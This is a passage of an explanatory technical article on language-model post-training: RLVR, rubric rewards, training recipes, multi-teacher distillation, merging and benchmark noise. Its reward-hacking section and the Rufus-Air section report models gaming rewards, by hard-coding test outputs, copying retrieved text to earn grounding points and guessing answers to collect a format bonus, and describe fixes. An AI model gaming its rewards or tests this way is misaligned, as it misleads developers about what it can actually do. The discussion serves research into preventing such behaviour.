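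Ai2's early RLVR stages covered a narrow range of tasks. *OLMo 2 32B* reports using prompts from GSM8K, MATH and IFEval for that model. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues extended RLVR to code and general chat, and made training about four times faster.

Olmo 3.1 Think was trained for an extra three weeks, whereas all of Olmo 3's original post-training had taken about nine days. According to Ai2, the longer run raised the score on the ZebraLogic puzzles by more than 4 points, in addition to the gains on AIME, IFEval and IFBench described earlier.

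The finished model beats Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on AIME 2025 (78.1 to 70.9) and IFBench (68.1 to 37.3), but trails it on graduate-level science (GPQA, 57.5 to 67.3). The two models differ in much more than reinforcement learning, but one would expect this pattern from a method that rewards tasks a program can check and supplies no new facts. The IFBench lead is also partly due to training on similar tasks, because Ai2's training prompts drew on IFEval's constraints and on a training set made to go with IFBench.

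The most recent results come from Olmicro, Ai2's suite of small models. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the 2.7-billion-parameter base model raised its MATH-500 score from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). Park's *Olmicro* (2026) reports a score of 35% on AIME 2026 for this size, from experiments that included both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that even the smallest models improved substantially at mathematics with relatively little compute.

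Some of a 40-point gain on MATH-500 probably comes from learning to give answers in the format the verifier accepts, rather than from learning mathematics. A member of the Olmo 3 team writes in *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* that the answer format matters especially for models trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base, since no earlier stage has taught them to follow it. Even random rewards have raised some models' scores, probably because of contaminated training data. Olmicro's training data is public, so outsiders can check it for contamination. Park points out that Ai2 released only the base models, without the post-trained models or the post-training code, so anyone who wants to examine the post-trained versions has to repeat the training.

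### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Many researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They reasoned that if training had taught a model something new, the trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even with many attempts. They compared pass@k for base models and their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up at large k and often overtook them.

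Averages can rise while coverage falls. Here is an invented benchmark of 100 problems:

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on 60 medium problems | 30% | 80% |
| Success per attempt on 40 hard problems | 1% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 18% | 48% |
| pass@256 | 97% | 60% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but the base model does better when given 256 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

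GRPO can easily produce this pattern. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight samples contain a correct answer, so hard problems rarely provide a training signal. Meanwhile, training on medium problems makes the policy favour whatever works there. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them and finds the losses among those it solves only occasionally.

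Verma found a different kind of loss after training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Its AIME score in thinking mode, where the model reasons at length, fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. In a comparable run that trained only a small set of added weights, the score was 46.7%. Each figure averages three or four evaluation runs, so the drop is much larger than ordinary variation, but each method had only one training run.

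The measurements behind the sharpening argument are sound, and RLVR can even remove abilities. But it is harder to conclude from pass@k that RLVR adds no new ones.

Luck can explain part of the base models' success at large k, but not all of it. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and a base model that writes varied nonsense gets some credit. But Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that it was often valid. They also saw similar results on programming problems, where a random program won't pass the tests.

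A bigger difficulty is deciding which abilities are new. A language model gives every token some probability, so a base model with unlimited attempts would eventually write any solution. Whether it could already solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts it gets. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) fixes that number. Under its definition, training has extended what the model can do if the trained model solves problems that the base model couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts.

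That definition is reasonable, but the result depends on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The base model would solve it within 256 attempts only 2.5% of the time, so the test would usually classify the improvement as a new ability. With 100,000 attempts, the test would classify the same improvement as sharpening, even though the trained model would work the same for its users.

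Longer training can also help a policy learn problems it rarely solves. If a policy has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, all eight will probably fail. If training visits the problem ten times, for 80 attempts in total, the chance of at least one success rises to 55%, even if the policy hasn't improved. Training on that success then makes another more likely.

In the 2025 paper *ProRL*, NVIDIA researchers tested prolonged training on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained it for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of k, and it solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. This is good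 evidence against the claim that RLVR can never extend what a model can do, but it doesn't show that the shorter runs Yue and colleagues examined extended what their models could do. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also has more room to improve than a large one.

The 2026 papers mostly accept that ordinary RLVR sharpens what the base model can already do, and they try to change that. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* points out that the problems that most need new reasoning give no reward, and argues that a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can move the boundary of what the model can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* aims only to protect rare solutions that the base model already finds, and says that its method doesn't discover new ones.

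Other work looks at which parts of an answer reinforcement learning changes. Verma compared the probabilities a model assigned to 2,048 tokens of mathematics before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the 10% of tokens where the base model was most uncertain accounted for 70% of the total change. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests competing explanations by intervening on a base model as it works on hard competition problems. It attributes the gain from reinforcement learning to "a few decisions the base model would not make".

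These results suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a solution depends on ten uncertain choices, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises each chance to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. This is sharpening, because the base model already made each correct choice often, but it almost never produced the complete solution. "Sharpening" is therefore a fair description of how RLVR usually works, but a poor guide to how much the model will improve.

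### When the reward rises and the work gets worse

RLVR is effective against some kinds of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend, but not others. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* calls it effective at preventing reward hacking, and this is true of hacks that exploit a reward model's biases. However, a verifier checks only the conditions written into it, so a response can meet those conditions without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a program that stores the expected outputs of a function's three tests will pass them all, and a sentence that repeats "ocean" five times in a row satisfies an instruction to use the word five times.

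The risk grows when a developer adds rewards for good behaviour. Verma trained a search agent, a model that looks up information before answering a question. The total reward was a weighted sum. Its main part was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. Verma added points for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the retrieved text, and subtracted points for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed commands.

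The agent improved at first, and by step 500 it gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and the grounding measure about 88%, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, when the answers became extremely long. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run collapsed again by step 1,416.

According to the log, the agent was making only about one search per question at step 1,000. This suggests a simpler explanation than Verma's, which is that the agent had learned to look busy by searching a lot. An agent that searches once and copies words from the results into its answer avoids nearly all the penalties and earns the grounding points, whether or not the answer is right.

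Changing the weights would only have changed which shortcut paid best. Verma instead made the extra points depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + gate × extras, where gate = F1 × σ(F1)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. Suppose the reward for good behaviour is 0.4. Under the weighted sum, a completely wrong answer with good behaviour gets 0.4, more than a partly correct answer with an F1 of 0.3 and no behaviour reward. With the gate, the wrong answer gets 0 and the partly correct one still gets 0.3. A perfect answer with good behaviour gets 1 + 0.73 × 0.4 = 1.29.

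Verma reports that this stopped the hacking. In small ablations, a run without the gate didn't collapse but did worse, and a run rewarded on F1 alone collapsed into constant tool calls. So the extra rewards were useful, and the gate made them safer. The gate can't help a model that almost never answers correctly, because such a model rarely earns the extra rewards.

Verma noticed the problem only because of a separate accuracy measurement on held-out questions. The training score had been rising the whole time.

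### Tasks without a program check

A program can't tell whether a short story is good, so Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turn open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions. They show the policy both answers from a preference pair in random order and ask which is better. A program can then check whether the policy picked the answer that people or models had preferred.

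They trained two reasoning models on about 20,000 such questions and compared them with models trained against a reward model using the same amount of compute. On average across seven benchmarks of open-ended tasks, the new method scored 2.6 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.29 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one.

When trained on these questions alone, the policy only ever had to pick A or B, and its answers became very short. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by mixing in a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model, which brought back some of what they had wanted to avoid. The check is also weaker than it looks, because random guessing passes it half the time and the "correct" option is only as reliable as the original preference label.

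Rubric rewards leave the original task unchanged. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as accuracy, tone and presentation, for one prompt, and a judge model applies it to the policy's answer. In Xu and colleagues' system, the policy writes a reference answer by greedy decoding. It then writes several more answers, and the judge uses the rubric to compare each with the reference.

Judge models can favour whichever answer comes first, so Xu and colleagues have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins both times, ½ if it wins once and 0 if it never wins. If a judge always picks the first answer, every answer gets ½, so the policy learns nothing rather than learning the bias.

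Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes using grading criteria to train a research agent, which searches for documents and writes up what it finds. A single attempt can involve more than 100 searches, so Ai2 replaced the live web with stored documents, which cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 in its experiments. The agent has only 4 billion parameters, but it beat the strongest earlier open agent by an average of 9.7 points on ten benchmarks. Training on as few as 100 questions improved an agent on a new kind of research task.

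Judges are still less reliable than a program check, and GRPO can magnify their mistakes. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, and all eight answers in a group are bad. A perfect verifier would give them all 0, and the group would have no effect on training. The judge passes at least one of them 57% of the time. If it passes exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest a group of eight allows, and training makes a bad answer more likely. On harder prompts, a larger share of the reward comes from such errors.

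Random errors by the judge would partly cancel over thousands of groups, but systematic errors, such as favoring long or confident answers, add up, and the policy learns to produce such answers. When Xu and colleagues use their judge to make preference pairs for DPO, they keep only pairs on which it gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first. This removes many unstable verdicts, but not those where the judge consistently prefers the wrong answer.

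## Combining training stages and specialist models

A recipe is an ordered set of training stages that turns a base model into a finished one. Every stage changes the same parameters, so training for one skill can undo gains in another. *NebulaExp-8B* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. After three passes through the problems, the model's AIME 2025 score had risen from 71.3% to 75.4%, but its GPQA score had fallen from 55.6% to 52.5%. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) calls this the "see-saw" effect.

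### From three stages to many specialists

Tülu 3, from November 2024, has one of the simplest modern recipes: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, each done once. Olmo 3 kept that order a year later. DeepSeek-R1, released between the two, alternates fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on reasoning examples so that reinforcement learning would have some successes to build on. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model on reasoning problems, sampled many answers from the result, and fine-tuned on the good ones before a final round of reinforcement learning.

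Lambert discusses this history with Finbarr Timbers, a former colleague on Olmo 3, in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Most other leading recipes have dropped DPO. Lambert guesses that this is because DPO mostly corrects small flaws left by fine-tuning on data from other developers' models, which matters less to a company that generates the data with its own. Timbers suspects that some of these changes follow fashion more than careful ablations.

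DeepSeek made its next big change with V3.2 in December 2025. It trained six specialist models by reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one model on their answers, and finished with a single reinforcement learning run on a mixture of tasks. For V4, in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and combined them by distillation. Several other developers have adopted this design in 2026.

### Rufus-Air's eight stages

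Amazon's Rufus-Air team kept to a single line of stages. After supervised fine-tuning come seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting from the checkpoint before it. The table follows one target benchmark for each:

| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checks | GPQA | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Coding | Tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 | – |
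| Instruction following | Programs and a judge model | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| General agent | Programs | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| Coding agent | Tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Search agent | Judge model | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming, MCP-Atlas tests tasks that need several software tools, and BrowseComp tests questions that take persistent web searching. SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software problems that OpenAI kept after its review. The team tested the finished model on LiveCodeBench under different conditions, so its LiveCodeBench score doesn't belong in the table.

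Chang and colleagues ordered the other stages on the same principle that put RLHF last, starting with the rewards that are hardest to game. The instruction-following stage is an exception because it runs third even though it uses a judge model. The team reasoned that following instructions is close to what the model already does, which leaves little room to fool the judge. The order also goes roughly from basic skills to advanced ones. Instruction-following training produced larger gains from the reasoning checkpoint than from the fine-tuned one, perhaps because the model has to think through complicated constraints before it answers.

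In the search stage, for example, an early reward included a bonus for giving a final answer in the required format, and the policy learned to collect it by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward.

This order limits reward hacking but, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, does not protect earlier gains. Reasoning training raised the GPQA score by 5.3 points, while AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 and AIME 2026 by 2.6. The team had tuned this stage for GPQA and monitored AIME only as a safeguard. Each AIME has 30 problems, so both drops are smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth.

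The GPQA gain looks shakier further down the line. After the coding stage, the model scored 67.9, slightly below where it had started before reasoning training. After the instruction-following stage, it scored 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another, with no training in between. Coding practice may have damaged the model's science and later stages repaired it, but uneven measurement is at least as likely an explanation. (How large a difference has to be before it means anything is the subject of the next section.)

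The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6 to 67.8 in the coding-agent stage, a gain of 11 tasks, but was back at 65.6 in the finished model. The team didn't run this benchmark between the search and RLHF stages, so it's unclear which of them, if either, caused the drop. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line, rose from 40.2 to 42.7 over the same two stages, so the drop wasn't due to a general loss of coding-agent ability.

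Most of the other gains in the table survived, so Rufus-Air is decent evidence that a serial recipe can work, though not that this order is the best one. Earlier experiments and the available compute shaped the order, and the team didn't try training specialists and combining them.

### Many teachers, one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation begins with one fine-tuned checkpoint. The developer makes several copies and trains each by reinforcement learning on its own domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. These specialists then become teachers with fixed parameters. Another copy of the checkpoint, the student, generates answers to prompts from all the domains. At each position in an answer, the teacher for that prompt's domain computes its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

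Suppose that the student has written "The sum is even," and only three words could come next. With invented probabilities:

| Next word | Student | Teacher | ln(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.56 |
| but | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.69 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |

The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each difference by the student's probability:

0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.22 + 0.28 + 0.14 ≈ 0.19

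A version that needs less computation scores only the word the student generated. It replaces GRPO's advantage with that word's value in the last column. If the student generated "but", the advantage is −0.69, so training makes that word less likely. The advantage averages −0.19 over the student's samples, so on average both versions push the student in the same direction.

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the student would learn to copy the teacher's answers, which usually continue with "so". If the student still sometimes writes "but", it has to continue a sentence that the teacher rarely starts, and the examples offer little help with that. In on-policy distillation, the teacher provides its probabilities for exactly those sentences.

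The signal is also much denser than in GRPO, because each token gets its own advantage instead of sharing one with the rest of the answer. The method doesn't need a verifier. It adds little to the training time, because a teacher only has to process a finished answer, which is far quicker than generating one.

Developers differ on the details of the loss. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model that learned from four teachers through forward KL, which weights the differences by the teacher's probabilities instead. Forward KL is 0.18 in the example above. The choice between forward and reverse KL seems to matter little. In *MMVistaReason* (2026), a study of models that also process images, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3 with reverse KL and 72.8 with forward KL, while a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 74.4 with reverse KL and 74.2 with forward KL.

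### How much of the specialists' skill survives

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared six ways of combining skills, all starting from the same fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and measured how much of each specialist's gain the combined model kept. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the starting model scored 35.8 and the specialist 51.2. The distilled model scored 50.4, so it kept 14.6 of 15.4 points, or 95%. These are the averages over the three domains:

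| Method | Share of the gains |
|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 86% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains mixed | 88% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 94% |

The serial run shows the see-saw effect. It covered instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, and mathematics scores fell during the last stage. The final model kept 98% of the possible gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics.

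Most of the researchers work at Xiaomi, which developed multi-teacher distillation, and the method's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is small. More than half of that lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the two models differ by 8 tasks out of 500 and attempted each task once. However, *MMVistaReason* also found that multi-teacher distillation beat mixed reinforcement learning on average at both model sizes, and the better of its two loss versions matched or beat mixed reinforcement learning on each of 15 benchmarks.

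Ma and colleagues also report that distillation needs far fewer training samples than mixed training. In instruction following and software engineering, it came close to the specialists' level after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. These figures exclude the 150,000 to 175,000 answers used to train each specialist, so a developer that has to train the specialists first saves no samples overall.

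Hao and colleagues ran a smaller test, with four teachers, 10,000 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter student. The student's average over five benchmarks rose from 72.4 to 76.6. Taking the best teacher's score on each benchmark gives an average of 79.8. The test shows that the method works at this size, but the team did not compare it with serial or mixed reinforcement learning.

They also claim that the student outperformed its teachers in mathematics by recombining their knowledge, but the scores don't support this. On AIME 2025, the student scored 75.8 and the best teacher 75.4, a difference of about an eighth of a problem. On MATH-500, the student beat the teachers by 0.3 points, but it had scored slightly higher before distillation.

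### Distillation in large models

Xiaomi first used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters. These are some of its scores before and after distillation:

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
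| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On both parts of Arena-Hard, the best teacher was the student itself, as it had been before distillation.

According to the technical report, the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". That holds for mathematics and code, but the student closed less than a third of the gap with its teacher on BrowseComp and got worse at creative writing. Ma and colleagues' later table for the same model omits BrowseComp because it covers only teachers trained by reinforcement learning, and the best BrowseComp teacher came from supervised fine-tuning.

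By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal, such as GRPO's advantage for a correct answer. This reward favors correct answers even when the teacher is wrong, which may help explain why the student slightly outperformed its teachers in mathematics.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. DeepSeek fine-tuned each expert on data from its own domain, trained it with GRPO, and then trained one student on all the experts using reverse KL. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary. This measures the divergence more faithfully than looking at one sampled token, but it requires transferring a huge list of probabilities for every token of every answer. As a compromise, Ma and colleagues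 used only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, but this did no better than the single-token version.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with several reinforcement learning stages in a row. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a new pipeline in which a student model goes through supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and a warm-up before learning from specialist teachers. According to Interconnects, the pipeline uses more than ten teachers and two rounds of distillation.

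A second round can help because the combined student is a better starting point for new specialists. Ma and colleagues retrained their mathematics and instruction-following teachers from the distilled student and then distilled again, which raised the student's share of the original gains from 94% to 99%.

Distillation has not eliminated the see-saw effect either. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined while others were still improving. NVIDIA split the distillation of the Super model into two stages. In the second, it limited how strongly a teacher could lower the probability of any one token, which made training more stable. The Lightning model had no distillation stage of this kind.

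### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

A teacher model's feedback is useful only if the teacher can interpret the student's outputs. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist teacher with a much larger and stronger Qwen model that had not been trained from the student's checkpoint. The distilled student then scored 51.6% on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3% using the specialist and 54.5% before distillation. With the 64-token version of the loss, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1%.

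At the start, the average divergence per token was about 0.04 with the original teacher and about 0.19 with the larger one. The second figure is as large as the divergence in the example with three words. The larger teacher assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote, so the training signal mainly penalized the student's output and gave little indication of what to write instead.

Hao and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they taught instruction following with one teacher at a time. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the student's IFEval score by 13.2 points, a 32-billion-parameter one by 8.5 and a 235-billion-parameter one by 5.8, although the three teachers' own scores were within 1.5 points of each other. A newer 30-billion-parameter model, which had the highest IFEval score of any teacher, produced the largest gain at 14.4 points, so a strong teacher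 of a different size can still work well.

Specialists from the same developer can also diverge too much to combine easily. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that shared a starting model but had different post-training, and found that some of their abilities were hard to recover through distillation. Success depended heavily on the student's starting parameters, and a student with better benchmark scores wasn't reliably a better starting point.

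### Merging parameters

Model merging combines models by arithmetic on their parameters, without running them on any text. If a parameter is 1.0 in the shared checkpoint, 1.4 in the mathematics specialist and 0.8 in the coding specialist, averaging the specialists gives 1.1. Task arithmetic instead adds both changes, +0.4 and −0.2, to the original value, which gives 1.2. Developers can also scale the changes before adding them.

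Averaging three specialists shrinks each one's changes to a third of their size, which probably explains why Ma and colleagues' averaged model kept so little of the gains. Task arithmetic did nearly as well as mixed reinforcement learning, even though it needs no training beyond the specialists. It kept all of the gain in instruction following but only 73% of the gain in mathematics, and the result depends on how the changes are scaled.

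Merging and distillation can also be combined. Kim and colleagues start the student from an average of the teachers' parameters. During distillation, they add more of a teacher's changes wherever the student falls behind. Across five domains, this recovered more of the teachers' abilities than distillation starting from a plain average did.

Feuer describes a public map of more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, Marin's mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters. The map includes the data, code and design decisions for each version. The released model's ancestry contains 14 models and 15 connections. If each model had only one parent, there would be at most 14 connections, so at least one model has more than one parent, as a merged model does. The connections that aren't merges represent supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and final-token preference optimization, a form of preference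 training.

Most of these checkpoints got worse on at least some benchmarks, even though each generation improved overall under Marin's evaluation policy. Feuer compares post-training to a hedge maze, and Snowball's map is closer to a record of trial and error than to a plan.

### Recipes and the teams behind them

The published recipes for some strong 2026 models don't include multi-teacher distillation. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists, fine-tuned one model on their written reasoning, and finished with more reinforcement learning, much as DeepSeek had done for V3.2. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with supervised fine-tuning on text, then reinforcement learning on text and images together. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with reasoning, agent and general reinforcement learning in sequence, but it is a weaker example because its recipe includes distillation between stages and Hao and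 colleagues list it among the models that used on-policy distillation. Lambert cautions that recipes may be more alike in practice than their descriptions suggest.

Timbers wasn't sure how much better on-policy distillation is than fine-tuning on specialists' answers. In Ma and colleagues' test, the difference was largest in software engineering, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of the tasks and the fine-tuned one 45.8%. In instruction following, fine-tuning did slightly better. If these results from a 30-billion-parameter model carry over to larger ones, a developer that mainly wants an agent has more reason to switch to distillation than one that wants a chatbot.

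Lambert and Timbers think team structure explains much of the variety. Ai2 could not expand its organisation the way a large company can, and Lambert sees this as a big reason why Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have so few stages. With specialist models, a company can give each domain to a separate group, which chooses its own rewards and settings. If a run fails, only that group has to start again, whereas a failure in a mixed run holds up everyone.

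The groups can't be entirely independent, though. In a passage Lambert reads from the Nemotron 3 Ultra report, NVIDIA says teachers from substantially different training pipelines did not combine well. The company ran into this problem because its teams were developing the teachers and the student at the same time.

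## Random variation in scores and the choice of a checkpoint

The Rufus-Air team got GPQA scores of 71.1 and 73.4 for the same checkpoint. If the team had trained the model between the two tests, the 2.3-point difference would have looked like progress.

Four things can change a score even when the training method is no better. Each one casts doubt on a different claim:

| What varies | How to measure it | Claim it affects |
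|---|---|---|
| The questions in the benchmark | Use other questions of the same kind | The model is better at this kind of task |
| The sampled answers | Run the same test again | This checkpoint scores higher on this benchmark |
| Rounding in the computation | Change the hardware or software | Other people will get the same score |
| The training seed | Repeat the training | The training method is better |

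The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. (Serving errors and time limits can change scores too, but those effects don't average out over repeated runs.)

### Luck with questions and luck with answers

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have written. Suppose a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p of them right. The standard error of its score is the typical distance from what it would average over many benchmarks of the same kind:

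√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or 7.3 points, on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, and 1.8 points on 500 questions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time, so a model that scores 80% on AIME could easily have a true accuracy of 70% or 90%.

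The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but five rewordings of one question are not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such rewordings, so it treats all versions of a question as one unit when estimating error.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance p(1 − p) into two parts. One part comes from the questions, because some are harder than others and a different set would give a different average. The other comes from the answers, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next.

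Take an invented test of 30 questions. A model always solves 18 of them and solves the other 12 half the time, so its accuracy is 80%. The total variance of 0.16 consists of 0.06 from the questions and 0.10 from the answers. Averaging over k answers per question, as avg@k does, divides only the 0.10 by k:

| Answers per question | Error from answers | Error from questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
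| 1 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

The errors combine as squares, so the columns can't be added directly. Bringing the standard error below 4.5 points would require more questions, because even a million answers per question wouldn't do it.

### Olmo 3's repeated runs

Ettinger and colleagues measured the noise in their post-training benchmarks by evaluating 14 models three times each. They took the standard deviation of each model's three scores and averaged it over the models. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the gap that two runs of the same model would exceed only 5% of the time, which is 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation.

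| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Gap exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| AIME 2024, 32 answers per problem | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, 10 answers per problem | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |

The AIME score varied by 0.54 points between runs, far below the 7.3-point standard error from the formula, partly because each run used 32 answers per problem but mainly because every run used the same 30 problems. The variation between runs is an estimate of how much the score would change if Ai2 repeated the test. Someone who wants help with mathematics needs to know how the model would do on other, similar problems, and the standard error measures that uncertainty. For a model that scores 80% and varies by only 0.54 points between such runs, the choice of problems alone still contributes an error of about 6.6 points.

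By this measure, Rufus-Air's 2.3-point difference on GPQA is a usual size for reruns. If its GPQA scores vary about as much as those of the 14 models, its 5.3-point gain from reasoning training and its 5.6-point drop after the coding stage are larger than reruns usually produce, so something besides random variation in its answers probably contributed to both.

LiveCodeBench was one of the noisier benchmarks until the Olmo team averaged over ten answers, according to Lambert. Averaging works on every benchmark but can take a lot of compute. Evaluation already took 10 to 20% of the team's compute while they developed their recipe on the 7-billion-parameter model.

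### Reasoning benchmarks and hardware

Scores averaged over fewer answers vary much more between tests. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B Think scored 71.7, 67.9 and 70.8 in three tests on AIME 2024, each with eight answers per problem. When averaged over three years of AIME and another competition, HMMT, the model's scores ranged only from 62.2 to 63.5.

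Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) presents AIME 2025 accuracy as a distribution over many runs rather than a single number, and notes that even two sets of five runs can differ. It adds that large models can give different answers even at a temperature of zero. Rounding alone can change a token, and in long reasoning one changed token near the start can lead to a different answer. Open Evals lists the hardware, the number of questions processed at once, the software that runs the model, and the numerical precision as causes of this variation.

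*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports variations of 5 to 15 points on small benchmarks across 20 runs of each of nine models. The paper calls these standard deviations, but a score based on 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the larger figures are probably the gap between the best and worst runs.

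They also ran the same models on five computer clusters and saw AIME 2024 scores differ by up to 8 points. Some of this difference may be random variation in the sampled answers that averaging did not remove. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, averages of ten runs have a standard deviation of about 1.9, and the best and worst of five such averages would typically differ by more than 4 points even on identical machines.

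Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small models that other teams had trained further by reinforcement learning, many of them starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Under uniform conditions, the gains on AIME 2024 were within the variation in the starting model's own scores. The original scores for the open reasoning models they surveyed were based on anywhere from 1 to 64 runs.

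This is good reason to distrust a small gain from a single run. The gains could still be real, because an average over many runs is far more precise than one run, and a real 3-point improvement could fall well within the starting model's range. Nor does this cast doubt on large gains such as R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 71.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, which is sensible for AIME but doesn't reduce the error that comes from having only 30 problems. In the invented example, ten answers per question still leave a standard error of 4.8 points.

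### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models usually find the same questions hard. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop and the gap between them barely changes. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each question:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 500 questions, with these invented results:

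| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
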